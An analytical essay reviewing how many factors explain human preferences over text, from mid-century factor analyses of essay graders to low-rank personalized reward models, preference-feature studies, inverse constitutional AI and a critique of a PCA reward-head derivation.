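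Even a complete table of exact scores can be approximately low-rank when many traits determine the scores. In *Why are Big Data Matrices Approximately Low Rank?*, Udell and Townsend (2017) prove that if each entry is a smooth function of traits of its row and column, the rank needed to approximate every entry to a fixed accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the table's size, however many traits there are. They therefore warn against concluding that a few genres explain film preferences just because the table of ratings is nearly low-rank. However, this result guarantees a low rank only for very large tables. With errors of up to 0.1 allowed, their general bound for the identity matrix is lower than the full rank only above about 87,000 rows, so it guarantees nothing for a study with a few hundred raters.

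A reward model can fill in every missing entry, but the completed table then describes the model. Troshin and colleagues completed tables with reward models trained on toxic comments and on product reviews, and the ranks were mostly below the length of the models' representations. The same kind of model could fit an artificial table of rank 1,024, so it could have represented higher ranks. Low-rank tables also fit the training data closely, so the models may have learned low-rank tables because the data didn't require higher ranks.

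The usual safeguard is to hide some known scores and check whether a low-rank fit predicts them. This works only if different people scored the same texts. If each text was scored by only one person, hiding that score leaves the text with none. A rank-1 table can fit such a dataset perfectly, even if a full table of the same people's scores would have a high rank.

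## Factor analyses of how people judge text

Researchers were counting the factors in people's judgments of writing decades before anyone trained a reward model. In their studies every reader graded every text, which rarely happens in modern preference datasets. The resulting tables show fairly directly how readers differ, though only for a few dozen readers at a time.

Factor analysis starts from the correlation between the grades of each pair of readers, which is 1 if the grades rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. A factor is a hidden pattern of scores across the texts that would explain why several readers' grades correlate. A reader's loading on a factor measures how closely their grades follow it. If one factor explains all the correlations, the readers share a single ranking of the texts and differ only in how closely they follow it. If some readers agree with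 one another more than that ranking can explain, perhaps because they all mark down bad spelling, the analysis needs a second factor.

### Essay readers in 1950 and 1961

In *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, Torgerson and Green (1950) analyzed the grades that 20 readers gave to 38 essays. They found one large general factor, which indicates considerable agreement, and three weak ones. The weak factors might reflect schools of thought about good writing, but Torgerson and Green warned that they might also be chance groupings. With only 38 essays, about a third of the 190 pairs of readers would show a correlation above .16 or below -.16 by chance, even if their tastes were unrelated.

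Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, ran a much larger study for the Educational Testing Service in the US. Their 53 readers, who included English teachers, scientists, editors, lawyers and business executives, graded 300 papers by college freshmen on a nine-point scale. The researchers left the grading uncontrolled to see how much educated people disagree. Every paper received at least five different grades, 94% received at least seven, and the median correlation between two readers was .31.

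Although the readers disagreed, Diederich and colleagues found a substantial core of agreement on general merit, and five "schools of thought" that accounted for most of the systematic differences. The five became known as ideas, mechanics, organization, wording and flavor (Haswell, *Paul B. Diederich?*, 2014). The schools did not simply follow profession, since readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another.

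More than half the variability in grades was either random error or preferences unique to a single reader. Such preferences can be stable, in which case they add dimensions that factor analysis misses. For example, if only one reader consistently marks down sports metaphors, that habit raises the rank of the table of grades by one, but factor analysis groups it with error because no other reader shares it. If each of the 53 readers had a different quirk, the table of their error-free grades would have rank 53, yet the analysis could still yield five factors. The five factors therefore describe only differences shared by groups of readers. Readers would have to grade the same papers twice to separate individual taste from error.

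### A weak correlation and a reliable average

A correlation of .31 sounds too low for the readers to have much in common. But averaging can recover a shared signal from very noisy judgments. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability R of the average of k readers when any two of them correlate at r:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Reliability here means the expected correlation between the average grade from k readers and the average from another k readers of the same kind. In the formula, 31% of the variance in a reader's grades is shared and 69% is individual. Averaging divides the individual part by k and leaves the shared part unchanged. The reliability is therefore .31 / (.31 + .069), or about .82, for ten readers and about .96 for all 53. Two panels of ten would rank the papers in much the same order, even though any two of their members would often disagree.

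The calculation uses the median correlation as if it held for every pair, and it treats readers as interchangeable. A panel that cared mostly about mechanics would agree less with a panel that cared mostly about ideas.

Like the average, a reward model fitted to pooled choices can match the shared ranking well and still predict individuals poorly. Even a perfect measure of the shared part would correlate at only √.31, or .56, with one reader's grades. Averaging removes stable individual tastes as thoroughly as it removes mistakes, so a reliable average is not evidence that people want the same thing. It also preserves mistakes that readers share, such as overrating confident prose, so even a very reliable average can differ from readers' considered preferences.

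Like the 1961 study, *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found limited agreement among judges. Its trained annotators agreed only moderately when they judged responses tailored to particular users. Reward models trained on such ratings reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings, roughly the same as strong language models acting as judges.

### Factors among adjectives

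In *Vectors of Prose Style* (1960), Carroll instead used factor analysis to find which qualities people perceive in prose. He took 150 passages of about 300 words from novels, scientific papers, sermons, legal documents and weak high-school compositions. Eight judges rated each passage on 29 scales, such as clear–hazy and humorous–serious. Carroll averaged the eight ratings, added 39 objective measures such as sentence length, and looked for factors among the 68 scores. Averaging the ratings first removed differences between judges from the analysis.

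He found six interpretable factors: general evaluation, personal affect, ornamentation, abstractness, seriousness, and a contrast between characterizing and narrating. Seventeen of the 29 scales loaded on general evaluation, including good–bad, clear–hazy, original–trite and graceful–awkward, so one number largely summarizes the judges' average opinion of a passage. The other five factors were largely independent of general evaluation. For example, judges rated ornamented prose about as highly as plain prose on average.

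None of the 39 objective measures loaded on general evaluation, so a text's score on this factor may be hard to compute from the text, even though it is a single number. Carroll's counts of pronouns and clauses were crude compared with a modern representation, but they correlated with several of the other factors.

The judges also agreed less about quality than about description. The reliability of the eight-judge average was .92 for humorous–serious but only .64 for weak–strong. The Spearman–Brown formula implies that the correlations between single judges were about .59 and .18. The median scale had a reliability of .80, which implies a correlation of .33, close to what Diederich and colleagues found among essay readers.

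Carroll raised the objection that the factors might describe the adjectives rather than the prose, since anyone who calls a passage "good" is likely to call it "pleasant" too. He replied that such meanings need some support in the real world, and pointed to the many correlations between the ratings and his objective counts. That reply works for ornamentation, which correlated with long sentences and long paragraphs. It is weakest for general evaluation, the factor that matters most here, because no objective count correlated with it.

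People list many more criteria when they name their own. In Bob Broad's *What We Really Value* (2003), participants at one university named 89 kinds of criteria behind their judgments of students' writing. Of these, 46 concerned the text, 22 concerned its context and 21 were other influences on the decision. Haswell recounts that Broad accused the 1961 study of setting out to simplify and standardize the evaluation of writing. Haswell defends the study by arguing that Diederich wanted a common vocabulary to help teachers resolve their differences.

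Grades can reveal only five factors even if readers name 89 criteria. If all readers care equally about a thesis statement, that criterion affects the general factor but doesn't divide readers into schools of thought. If thin ideas and poor organization usually occur in the same papers, it is hard to tell from grades alone which of the two a reader dislikes. Readers may also name criteria that have little effect on the grades they give.

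### Reward models with a few shared scores

Because annotators overlap so little in modern preference datasets, researchers build a low rank into the reward model and check how well it predicts choices that they held back. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, give each person i a score of the form

rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ·R(x, y)

where R(x, y) is a list of B scores that everyone shares, called basis rewards, and wᵢ is that person's own list of B weights. The shared part is a matrix that turns the 4,096-entry representation from an existing reward model into the B scores. For a new person, the method leaves the matrix alone and learns only the weights, from a handful of comparisons. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so each person's score is a blend of the basis rewards. A taste for long answers and a taste for short ones would need separate basis rewards.

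The table compares LoRe with a single Bradley–Terry score fitted to everyone, using the same representations. Accuracy is the share of held-out choices that each model predicted correctly, averaged over people in the training data and new people.

| Dataset | People | One shared score | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM (conversations with chatbots) | 1,286 participants | 62.5% | 71.0% |
| Reddit TL;DR (summaries), 100 comparisons per training worker | 40 paid workers | 60.0% | 65.6% |
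| Reddit TL;DR, 150 comparisons per training worker | 40 paid workers | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| PersonalLLM, most diverse setting | 2,000 simulated users | 86.4% | 93.8% |

The most impressive of these results is on PRISM, where LoRe was as accurate for new people as for those in the training data, although each person supplied fewer than four comparisons on average. But so few comparisons can hardly show whether people differ in three ways or thirty.

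Some of LoRe's advantage may also be unrelated to differences between people. On Reddit TL;DR, an extra 50 comparisons per training worker raised the single score's accuracy by 3.7 points and LoRe's by only 0.9, which halved the gap. If differences in taste had caused the whole gap, more data should not have narrowed it. A simple check would be to give each person another person's weights and measure how far accuracy falls.

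*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) imposes low rank on the changes to each person's copy of the model's parameters instead of on the scores. On Reddit TL;DR, the method was 74.65% accurate with Llama-3 8B, against 73.25% for the best earlier method. With GPT-J 6B, an older model, it reached only 66.93%, so the choice of base model mattered far more than how the method represented individuals.

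Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same design as LoRe in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. They chose questions adaptively, so 10 to 20 answers were enough to estimate a new user's weights. Real users preferred the resulting responses to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time. Some of the changes might have pleased almost anyone, so this comparison doesn't separate individual taste from general improvement.

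Shenfeld and colleagues also point out that the shared scores are not unique. If two basis rewards measure ideas and wording, for example, we can replace them with their sum and difference, adjust everyone's weights to match, and get the same predictions. Classical factor analysis has the same freedom, and analysts choose among the equivalent solutions by a rule that favors easily interpreted factors. The number of factors is therefore more meaningful than their names.

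### How accuracy changes with the number of factors

If human disagreement has a low rank, a model's accuracy should rise with the first few shared scores and then level off. There is little published evidence for this. Bose and colleagues chose B, the number of shared scores, by cross-validation from values between 2 and 50, but report neither the value they chose nor the accuracy at other values.

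Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the number of base functions in *One Adapts to Any*. Accuracy rose slightly with a second function, and adding more made little difference. With a single base function, any two users must rank all responses either identically or in exactly opposite orders. If a second function barely helps, either one ranking suits nearly everyone or the comparisons contain too little information to detect other differences.

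Shenfeld and colleagues found that performance stopped improving at about the point where the eigenvalues of their data, which measure how much variation each successive pattern adds, leveled off. The agreement is encouraging, but it shows only how many patterns the dataset can support. Shenfeld and colleagues describe low dimension as an assumption. A year later, *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) cites LoRe and describes it as something researchers have observed. The paper proposes learning the basis rewards once and reusing them for annotators who join later. If the later annotators disagree about something the first group did not, no weighting of those rewards will capture it.

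Simulated users make the evidence for low-dimensional preferences look stronger than it is. Every PersonalLLM user in the LoRe experiments is a weighted mixture of the same ten reward models, so the table of their scores has rank at most 10, regardless of how real people's preferences vary. High accuracy on these users shows that the method can find low-rank structure when it exists.

Barreto and colleagues built simulated users from 13 measurable features of a response, including its length, its share of adverbs and how many of its words also appear in the prompt. Each user either likes or dislikes each feature, which makes 2¹³, or 8,192, possible users. The researchers' reward-feature model, which has the same form as LoRe but also trains the network underneath, was not given these features and had to learn its own from the users' choices. With 32 or more learned features, accuracy hardly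 fell as users' tastes became more varied. Since a model with more than twice the true number of features worked well, the size of a successful model is a poor estimate of how many factors underlie people's preferences.

In another test, Barreto and colleagues used eight or ten existing reward models as stand-ins for users. They kept only examples where at least three of the models disagreed with the majority, because the models otherwise agreed too often for personalization to matter. On those examples, the reward-feature model matched or beat a single shared score in most cases. Each stand-in had learned from many people's pooled choices, so those people's differences had probably averaged out.

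### More raters or more comparisons per rater

Barreto and colleagues also proved a bound on how well performance on a sample of raters reflects performance on the whole population. Suppose m randomly chosen raters each make n comparisons. For any fixed model, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between its average penalty on these data and its average penalty across the population is at most

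(1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + V))], where g = ln(2/δ)

The penalties are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. W is the average variance of the penalty within one rater's comparisons, and V is the variance between raters in their average penalties. Collecting more comparisons per rater shrinks W/n but does not change V, so the bound never reaches zero with a fixed number of raters. With more raters, it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√m.

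To take some invented values, let W = 0.04, V = 0.01 and δ = 0.05:

| Raters | Comparisons per rater | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 0.076 |
| 50 | Unlimited | 0.070 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.030 |

The first and last rows have the same number of comparisons, but spreading them over ten times as many people cuts the bound by more than half. The 40 or so contractors behind InstructGPT could not have represented a large and varied public well, no matter how long they worked.

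Counting factors requires many comparisons from each person. A single comparison helps estimate the average preference but reveals almost nothing about how one person's preferences relate to each other. In the experiments with 13 features, the 32-feature model predicted a new user's choices with 59% accuracy after five comparisons, 71% after ten, 77% after 30 and 79% after 90. A dataset with only a few comparisons per person can estimate the average preference well and still make people's preferences look simpler than they are.

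### Texts that hide disagreement

People can reveal a difference in taste only if the texts they compare differ in the relevant way. Suppose one person likes religious language in a condolence message and another dislikes it equally. If one message is religious enough that the first person scores it 2 points above the alternative and the second scores it 2 points below, the first picks it 88% of the time and the second 12% of the time. A few comparisons would tell them apart. If the gap is only 0.1 points because the messages are so alike, the rates are about 52.5% and 47.5%, and a researcher would need roughly 1,600 comparisons from each person to detect the difference reliably. A factor analysis of an ordinary dataset would not show this difference, even though the two people disagree as much as before.

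*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports a survey in which 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose between hand-picked responses to everyday chatbot prompts. The researchers scored these choices on two axes that an earlier analysis had identified as the main ones in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on physical and economic security to an emphasis on self-expression. In every country, most people's choices averaged out near the middle, but a substantial share fell clearly in each quadrant. The responses of 21 language models sat almost entirely in the secular, self-expressive quadrant when the models wrote in English, and matched only 41% of people's scores.

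Preference datasets usually get their candidate texts by sampling models repeatedly. In the experiments, a set of four responses sampled this way contained a traditional one 15% of the time on average. Asking a model to write four responses that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

The researchers then held the rater constant and changed only the texts. They took prompts from PRISM, the dataset on which LoRe made its largest gain with real people, and had GPT-4o choose the response that better fitted one fixed value, such as traditionalism. When they trained models on these choices using PRISM's original responses, the trained models expressed the value better than the untrained ones only about half the time, no better than chance. With the deliberately varied responses, they did so 70% to 90% of the time. The simulated rater's preference was strong, simple and perfectly consistent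 in both cases, but the original texts were too alike for the models to learn it.

So a low rank on PRISM may partly reflect how similar language models' answers are. The survey can't be used to find the true number of factors either, because its responses were designed to vary along value dimensions chosen in advance. The same researchers' Community Alignment dataset is better suited to the question. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people, with a median of 67 per person against 19 in PRISM, and most of its candidate responses came from prompts that asked for variety. Fitting models of rank 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 to some of each person's choices and testing them on the rest would give a more trustworthy curve of accuracy against rank than any of the results above.

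## Features that explain choices between responses

Factor analysis counts the ways people differ, so it misses any quality that everyone values equally. To count those qualities too, researchers have to find which differences between the texts of two responses predict the recorded preference.

### Thirty-two features against a reward model

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) learned a separate list of candidate features from each of seven preference datasets. A handwritten list would miss any features the researchers didn't think of. An OpenAI model turned every response into an embedding, a vector of 1,536 numbers that summarizes the text's meaning. The researchers subtracted one response's embedding from the other's and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. Its dictionary had only 32 features, and on average four were active for each pair.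 A feature's value is positive when response A has more of it and negative when response B does.

GPT-5 then read five pairs with high values of each feature and described what they had in common, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model applied each description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discarded descriptions that didn't significantly match the feature's values. About 20 of the 32 descriptions passed this test in an average dataset. People's choices are used only at the end, when a logistic regression predicts the chosen response from the 32 values.

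Movva and colleagues score the predictions by AUC, the area under the curve. AUC is the probability that the model gives response A a higher chance in a random pair where the annotator chose A than in a random pair where the annotator chose B. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. AUC is usually higher than accuracy on these data. On Community Alignment, for example, a reward model with an AUC of 0.769 picked the response the annotator chose 68.6% of the time.

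The table compares the 32 features with a regression on the full embeddings and with a 3-billion-parameter reward model, which also takes the prompt as input. The last column shows the features' gain over 0.5 as a fraction of the reward model's gain.

| Dataset | 32 features | Full embeddings | Reward model | Features' share of the reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena (public votes on chatbot answers) | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
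| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit (upvotes on comments) | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data) | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

On average, the features also achieve 84% of the full embeddings' gain. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier version of the work, reports that five to ten concepts account for much of what embeddings can predict. So a few nameable differences between responses predict recorded preference fairly well, at least on the kinds of prompt in these datasets.

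### What the missing third could be

Reducing the embeddings to 32 features accounts for only about 10 of the 33 percentage points by which those features fall short of the reward model's gain. The full embeddings achieve 77% of that gain on average, so the other 23 or so points are lost before the reduction.

The embeddings probably predict preferences less well than the reward model partly because they leave out the prompt. In HH-RLHF, responses that deflect or express uncertainty win 14 points less often than direct answers, but responses that go along with violent or illegal requests also win 14 points less often than refusals. A regression that uses only the responses must give refusal the same weight whatever the user asked. When Movva and colleagues added terms that combine the prompt's embedding with the response's, the embeddings' AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674, closing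 about a fifth of the gap to the reward model. But on average across datasets, the same terms added less than 0.01.

Correctness is another feature that may explain choices. Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, because they expected correctness to dominate choices there and thought embeddings were unlikely to capture it. They kept doubtful cases, but would probably have removed the question about a child's paracetamol dose. The 67% therefore describes prompts on which correctness, the hardest feature to compute, matters least. Some remaining prompts, such as requests for travel advice, can also have wrong answers, and the researchers suggest that correctness explains part of the gap.

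Dictionaries of up to 128 features predicted choices no better than a dictionary of 32. Yet on Community Alignment, the 128-feature dictionary contained 72 distinct features with reliable descriptions, compared with 24 in the 32-feature one. Responses evidently differ in many more ways that can be described than the regression needs to predict choices. Annotators either don't care about the additional differences or care too little for them to improve the predictions.

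### Features that change sign

Each dataset had its own dictionary, so 32 is not the number of features that matter across all of them. To compare datasets, Movva and colleagues chose a dozen general features and had a language model mark which response in each pair showed more of each. The effects often reversed between datasets. Flippant jokes raised a response's predicted chance of winning on Reddit and Arena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. Arena voters strongly favored an informal tone, but it had the largest negative effect of the dozen features on PRISM. Reddit users liked a critical stance, while Community Alignment annotators disliked it.

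The datasets have different raters, prompts and responses, so these comparisons can't show which of these differences causes a reversal. A joke may suit a Reddit thread and spoil an answer about a legal problem, even for the same reader. A single score could account for this by weighting humor according to the prompt, but it couldn't fit raters whose tastes differ.

A feature can also predict choices only because it correlates with something else that annotators care about. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasized sustainability won 34 points less often, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political center or on the left. After reading examples, the researchers concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. Annotators may have disliked the responses for being off topic, and a reward model could wrongly penalize mentions of sustainability in answers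 to a question about home insulation, where they are relevant.

The regression finds correlations, but the researchers also measured how changing the labels for one feature, refusal, affected a reward model. Refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning on Arena by 31 points, the largest effect there. A reward model trained on these votes picked the safe response in only 8.9% of RewardBench 2's safety tests, where guessing would score 25%. When the researchers reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest values of the refusal feature, the score rose to 46.2%. The model's scores on mathematics and instruction following barely moved, so a feature can strongly affect how a model handles dangerous requests while having little effect elsewhere.

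### Short lists of written principles

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2024) compresses recorded preferences into a few sentences. In constitutional AI, developers write principles and a language model judges responses by them. In the inverse method, a language model reads pairs of responses with the recorded choices and proposes principles that would explain the choices, such as "select the more polite output". The method then removes near-duplicates, tests each remaining principle against the recorded choices and keeps the few that fit best as a "constitution".

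With a constitution learned from 65 pairs, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human annotators on 68% of 65 new pairs from the AlpacaEval dataset. It agreed on 73% when the researchers simply asked it for the better output, so the short constitution lost information that GPT-4o already had.

The researchers also reversed every human choice and repeated the experiment. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution and 66% with one, which shows that a few sentences can redirect a judge. But reversing all of GPT-4o's ordinary verdicts scored 72%, so the instruction "pick the worse response" would have summarized this dataset better than the constitution did. Nearly all the detail needed to predict the choices came from GPT-4o's existing judgment.

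Findeis and colleagues also set the length of the constitution themselves. They chose five principles because accuracy leveled off there on artificial data built from three known rules. They caution that very different constitutions can fit the same choices equally well, and that annotators may not have used any of the principles.

Movva and colleagues compared the top ten features from their own method with the top ten principles from inverse constitutional AI on each of five datasets. When one regression included both lists, 34 of the 50 features and 21 of the 50 principles still predicted choices significantly. This averages 11 significant predictors per dataset, so ten items were too few even for the effects these two methods could find.

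### Principal components as preferences

PCA is an older way to find a short list of directions, but they are hard to interpret. When Movva and colleagues used PCA in place of the sparse autoencoder, they found reliable descriptions for only about five of 32 directions. Luo and colleagues nevertheless treat principal components as distinct human preferences. They used about 550,000 pairs of responses, some judged by humans and others by GPT models. They applied PCA to the differences z between the representations of chosen and rejected responses, then used the 50 directions of greatest variance and their opposites as 100 reward heads.

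Their argument for PCA starts from the usual way of fitting a reward head. Training looks for the w that maximizes the average of log σ(w·z) − λ|w|², where λ is a positive number that penalizes large weights. At the maximum the slope is zero:

average of (1 − σ(w·z))z − 2λw = 0

When w·z is small, 1 − σ(w·z) is approximately 1/2 + c(w·z), where c is a constant. Luo and colleagues then center the differences, which means subtracting their average so that the new average is zero. The 1/2 term disappears, leaving

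Σw = (2λ/c)w

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of z, which describes how the entries of z vary together. The principal components are the directions that Σ stretches or shrinks without turning, so the equation seems to imply that the preference direction is one of them.

But c is −1/4, because 1 − σ falls as its input rises. The equation then becomes Σw = −8λw. Taking the dot product of both sides with w gives the variance of w·z on the left and −8λ|w|² on the right. A variance can't be negative, so the only solution is w = 0, which means the reward head gives every text the same score.

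The approximation doesn't cause this problem. After centering, the average of w·z is zero for every w. Since log σ curves downward, spreading the values of w·z around zero can only lower the average of log σ(w·z), so w = 0 is the exact optimum. Fixing the length of w at 1 rules out w = 0, but then the same approximation favors the direction in which z varies least, which PCA ranks last. Luo and colleagues call the connection approximate, but their derivation gives no reason to prefer the directions of greatest variance.

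Centering causes the problem because the average difference, m, is the preference signal. It points from the typical rejected response to the typical chosen one. If we keep it, the same approximation gives

w = 2(Σ + 8λI)⁻¹m

where Σ is now the average of zzᵀ without centering, and I is the identity matrix. This w depends on m, and it gives less weight to directions in which responses vary a lot.

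For example, suppose the chosen response is always 1 unit more accurate than the rejected one, and is 10 units longer half the time and 10 units shorter the other half. Accuracy then predicts every choice, while length has no predictive value. But centering the differences makes every accuracy difference zero, so PCA returns length as the only direction of variation.

PCA makes almost no use of the choices. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses turns z into −z but doesn't change zzᵀ, which PCA uses to find directions. Without centering, PCA would find the same directions if annotators had chosen at random. With centering, the choices affect the result only through the mean, m, which the method subtracts.

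### What the PCA heads can do

The heads could still be useful in practice. Luo and colleagues tested them on RewardBench and on RPR, a benchmark whose pairs test particular criteria such as humor. The table compares the best PCA head in each category with a single reward head trained on the same data. The number in parentheses is the best head's rank by variance, counting from 0.

| Category | Gemma-2B, trained head | Gemma-2B, best PCA head | Llama-3 8B, trained head | Llama-3 8B, best PCA head |
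|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench overall | 73.3% | 73.5% (0) | 86.2% | 86.9% (0) |
| Difficult chat | 46.7% | 66.0% (3) | 68.4% | 69.5% (3) |
| Safety | 75.9% | 74.5% (0, 8) | 86.8% | 88.6% (0) |
| Reasoning | 75.9% | 82.1% (32) | 91.2% | 92.3% (0) |
| RPR overall | 71.4% | 73.5% (0) | 85.3% | 83.9% (0) |
| User-friendliness | 50.6% | 79.8% (9, 26) | 71.9% | 89.9% (10) |
| Storytelling | 66.2% | 82.5% (12) | 83.8% | 91.2% (5) |
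| Linguistic creativity | 81.7% | 88.5% (12) | 87.5% | 98.1% (37) |
| Scientific rigor | 88.1% | 88.1% (34) | 94.0% | 96.4% (0) |
| Humor | 69.0% | 96.4% (9) | 89.3% | 95.2% (7, 37) |

Head 0 does about as well overall as the trained head, but both base networks were already reward models. Their earlier training had pushed good and bad responses apart along the direction they scored, so that direction probably became the one with the most variance. Although the result seems to contradict the objection to the derivation, it is better evidence about trained reward models than about the number of factors in human preference.

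The category results are probably too high, because the researchers picked the best of 100 heads using the test pairs themselves, and some categories have little more than 80 pairs. But luck can't explain most of the gains. If every head performed at chance, the best of 50 directions and their opposites would score about 64% on 84 pairs, far below the 96.4% for humor.

In a fairer test, the researchers used a few labeled pairs from each category to weight the heads. For comparison, they did the same with 100 random heads. The table shows average accuracy on RPR with five labeled pairs per category. Where they tried two kinds of random head, it shows the better result.

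| Base network | Trained head, no adjustment | Random heads, weighted | PCA heads, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B reward model | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| Llama-3 8B reward model | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.1% |
| Gemma-2 9B, an ordinary chat model | 74.6% | 63.0% | 79.6% |

The PCA heads beat the random heads every time, so directions of large variance are a better basis than arbitrary directions. But on Gemma-2B, random heads gained 13 points over the trained head, compared with 19 for the PCA heads. Much of the gain there came from adjusting to each category, which was not done for the trained head.

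These experiments also don't show how many factors affect preference. Performance leveled off at about 100 heads, but a handful of labeled pairs is too few to determine the weights of hundreds of heads. With only three labeled pairs, fewer heads sometimes worked better.

### Variance among texts and variance in preference

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) get their dimensions from what a language model learned in training about why people choose things. They prompted the model for reasons to choose each option in 100 pairs, then had it condense those reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as "privacy" for moral dilemmas and "conciseness" for chatbot responses. They then used the model to compare options on each dimension and found the direction in a 4,096-entry embedding that best matched those comparisons.

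They report the share of "choice variance" that the dimensions capture. The last column shows the share that the best possible set of the same size would capture, which we calculated by dividing the reported share by its ratio to PCA's share.

| Domain | Named dimensions | Variance captured | Best possible with as many directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 10 | 15.1% | 26% |
| Movies | 10 | 14.6% | 31% |
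| Wines | 15 | 17.2% | 32% |
| Chatbot responses | 15 | 6.2% | 43% |

These percentages measure how much the embeddings of two randomly drawn options differ along the named dimensions. No human choices went into them, so they are not shares of human preference.

Variance in preference also depends on how much people care about each difference. Suppose two responses typically differ by 10 units in topic and 1 unit in accuracy, the two differences are unrelated, and readers care only about accuracy. Accuracy then accounts for about 1% (1/101) of the variance among the texts but all of the variance in preference. Dimensions that capture 99% of the variance among the texts could therefore miss everything readers care about.

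Fifteen well-chosen directions could capture 43% of the variance in chatbot responses, the highest share of the four domains, so the variation is fairly concentrated. The named dimensions capture only 6.2% because they don't align well with that variation. The low figure is therefore not evidence that preference over text is unusually complicated. One possible reason for the mismatch is that two randomly drawn responses may answer different prompts, in which case their embeddings would differ mostly in topic, which annotators don't choose between. The named dimensions for chatbot responses also overlap more than those in the other domains.

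Wojtowicz and colleagues ran two experiments, one on moral dilemmas (450 participants) and one on movies (449). Neither used chatbot responses. Each participant made 20 choices. The researchers fitted a separate set of ten weights to each person and directly tested whether those weights predicted choices left out of the fit. Some participants also saw statements about what their choices implied, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". They could keep each statement, remove it, or correct it on a five-level scale.

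| Change in accuracy | Moral dilemmas | Movies |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions instead of ten random directions | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| Adding keep-or-remove feedback | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) |
| Adding five-level feedback | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

Random directions are a weak baseline. If they are drawn from all possible directions, ten of them capture on average only 10/4,096, or 0.24%, of the variance, so they contain little information about any preference. The top ten principal components are a more informative comparison. They capture about twice as much variance as the named dimensions, yet they predicted choices no better for movies and worse for dilemmas. This supports the idea that people base their choices on a small part of the variation between options.

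This result doesn't show that ten dimensions are enough, because 20 choices per person are too few to detect a weak eleventh preference. The researchers also simulated people who cared about only two or three of the ten dimensions, so the ten covered everything that mattered to them. After 20 noisy choices, the fitted weights predicted their other choices with only 59% accuracy for dilemmas and 65% for movies.

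Participants' approval of a list is also poor evidence that the list explains their choices. For movies, participants could keep or remove statements about their tastes. They preferred the summary that used this feedback, even though the feedback hadn't improved predictions at all.

### How disagreement limits the count

Whether 32 features explain two thirds of the predictable signal depends on how much signal there is. If annotators disagree about a pair, no model can predict all their choices. The noise ceiling is the best score any predictor could reach on such data.

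Estimating the ceiling requires several votes per pair, and the average share of raters who vote with the majority overestimates it. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of choices between AI-generated graphic designs, has five raters per pair. On average, 74.1% of them vote with the majority, and the paper uses this figure as a ceiling. But five votes between two designs always produce a majority, so raters choosing at random would average 68.75% on the same measure.

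*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), which concerns emotion labels, avoids this problem by splitting the annotators of each text into two groups. One group's labels determine the best prediction, and the other's test it. Coin flips between two options would then score 50%, as they should. Under this method, a model beating the resulting ceiling by more than chance allows is a warning of a problem, such as test labels leaking into the training data.

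A single agreement rate doesn't determine the highest accuracy possible in predicting annotators' individual choices. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time. If they voted independently and all pairs were equally difficult, the best possible predictor would match 84% of their choices. If they were instead unanimous on 46% of pairs and guessed on the rest, they would agree just as often, but the best possible predictor would match only 73% of their choices.

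Movva and colleagues used their reward model's performance as an estimate of the highest achievable performance, partly because a larger model did no better. On Community Alignment, models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters reached 68.6% and 68.7% accuracy. These similar results could mean that both models had reached the limit or that both needed more data. If the highest possible average AUC were 0.85 instead of 0.766, the 32 features would account for 49% of the achievable gain instead of about two thirds.

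Noise also makes weak features hard to detect. Suppose a feature raises a response's chance of winning from 50% to 51%. Detecting this effect reliably takes about 20,000 pairs in which the responses differ in that feature. If only one pair in ten differs in this way, that means collecting 200,000 pairs in total. Detecting a 10-point effect takes only about 200 differing pairs. If annotators also click the wrong response 20% of the time, the 1-point effect shrinks to 0.6 points, and the number of differing pairs required rises from 20,000 to about 54,000.

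Weak features can have a large combined effect. If features vary independently, a hundred that typically shift the log-odds by 0.1 each contribute as much variance as four that shift them by 0.5 each. A study of modest size would find the four but could easily miss most of the hundred. One way to check for this would be to repeat the analysis on random subsets of different sizes and count the significant features at each size. If the count were still rising at the full size of the dataset, the list of significant features would be short more because the data were limited than because the preference was simple.

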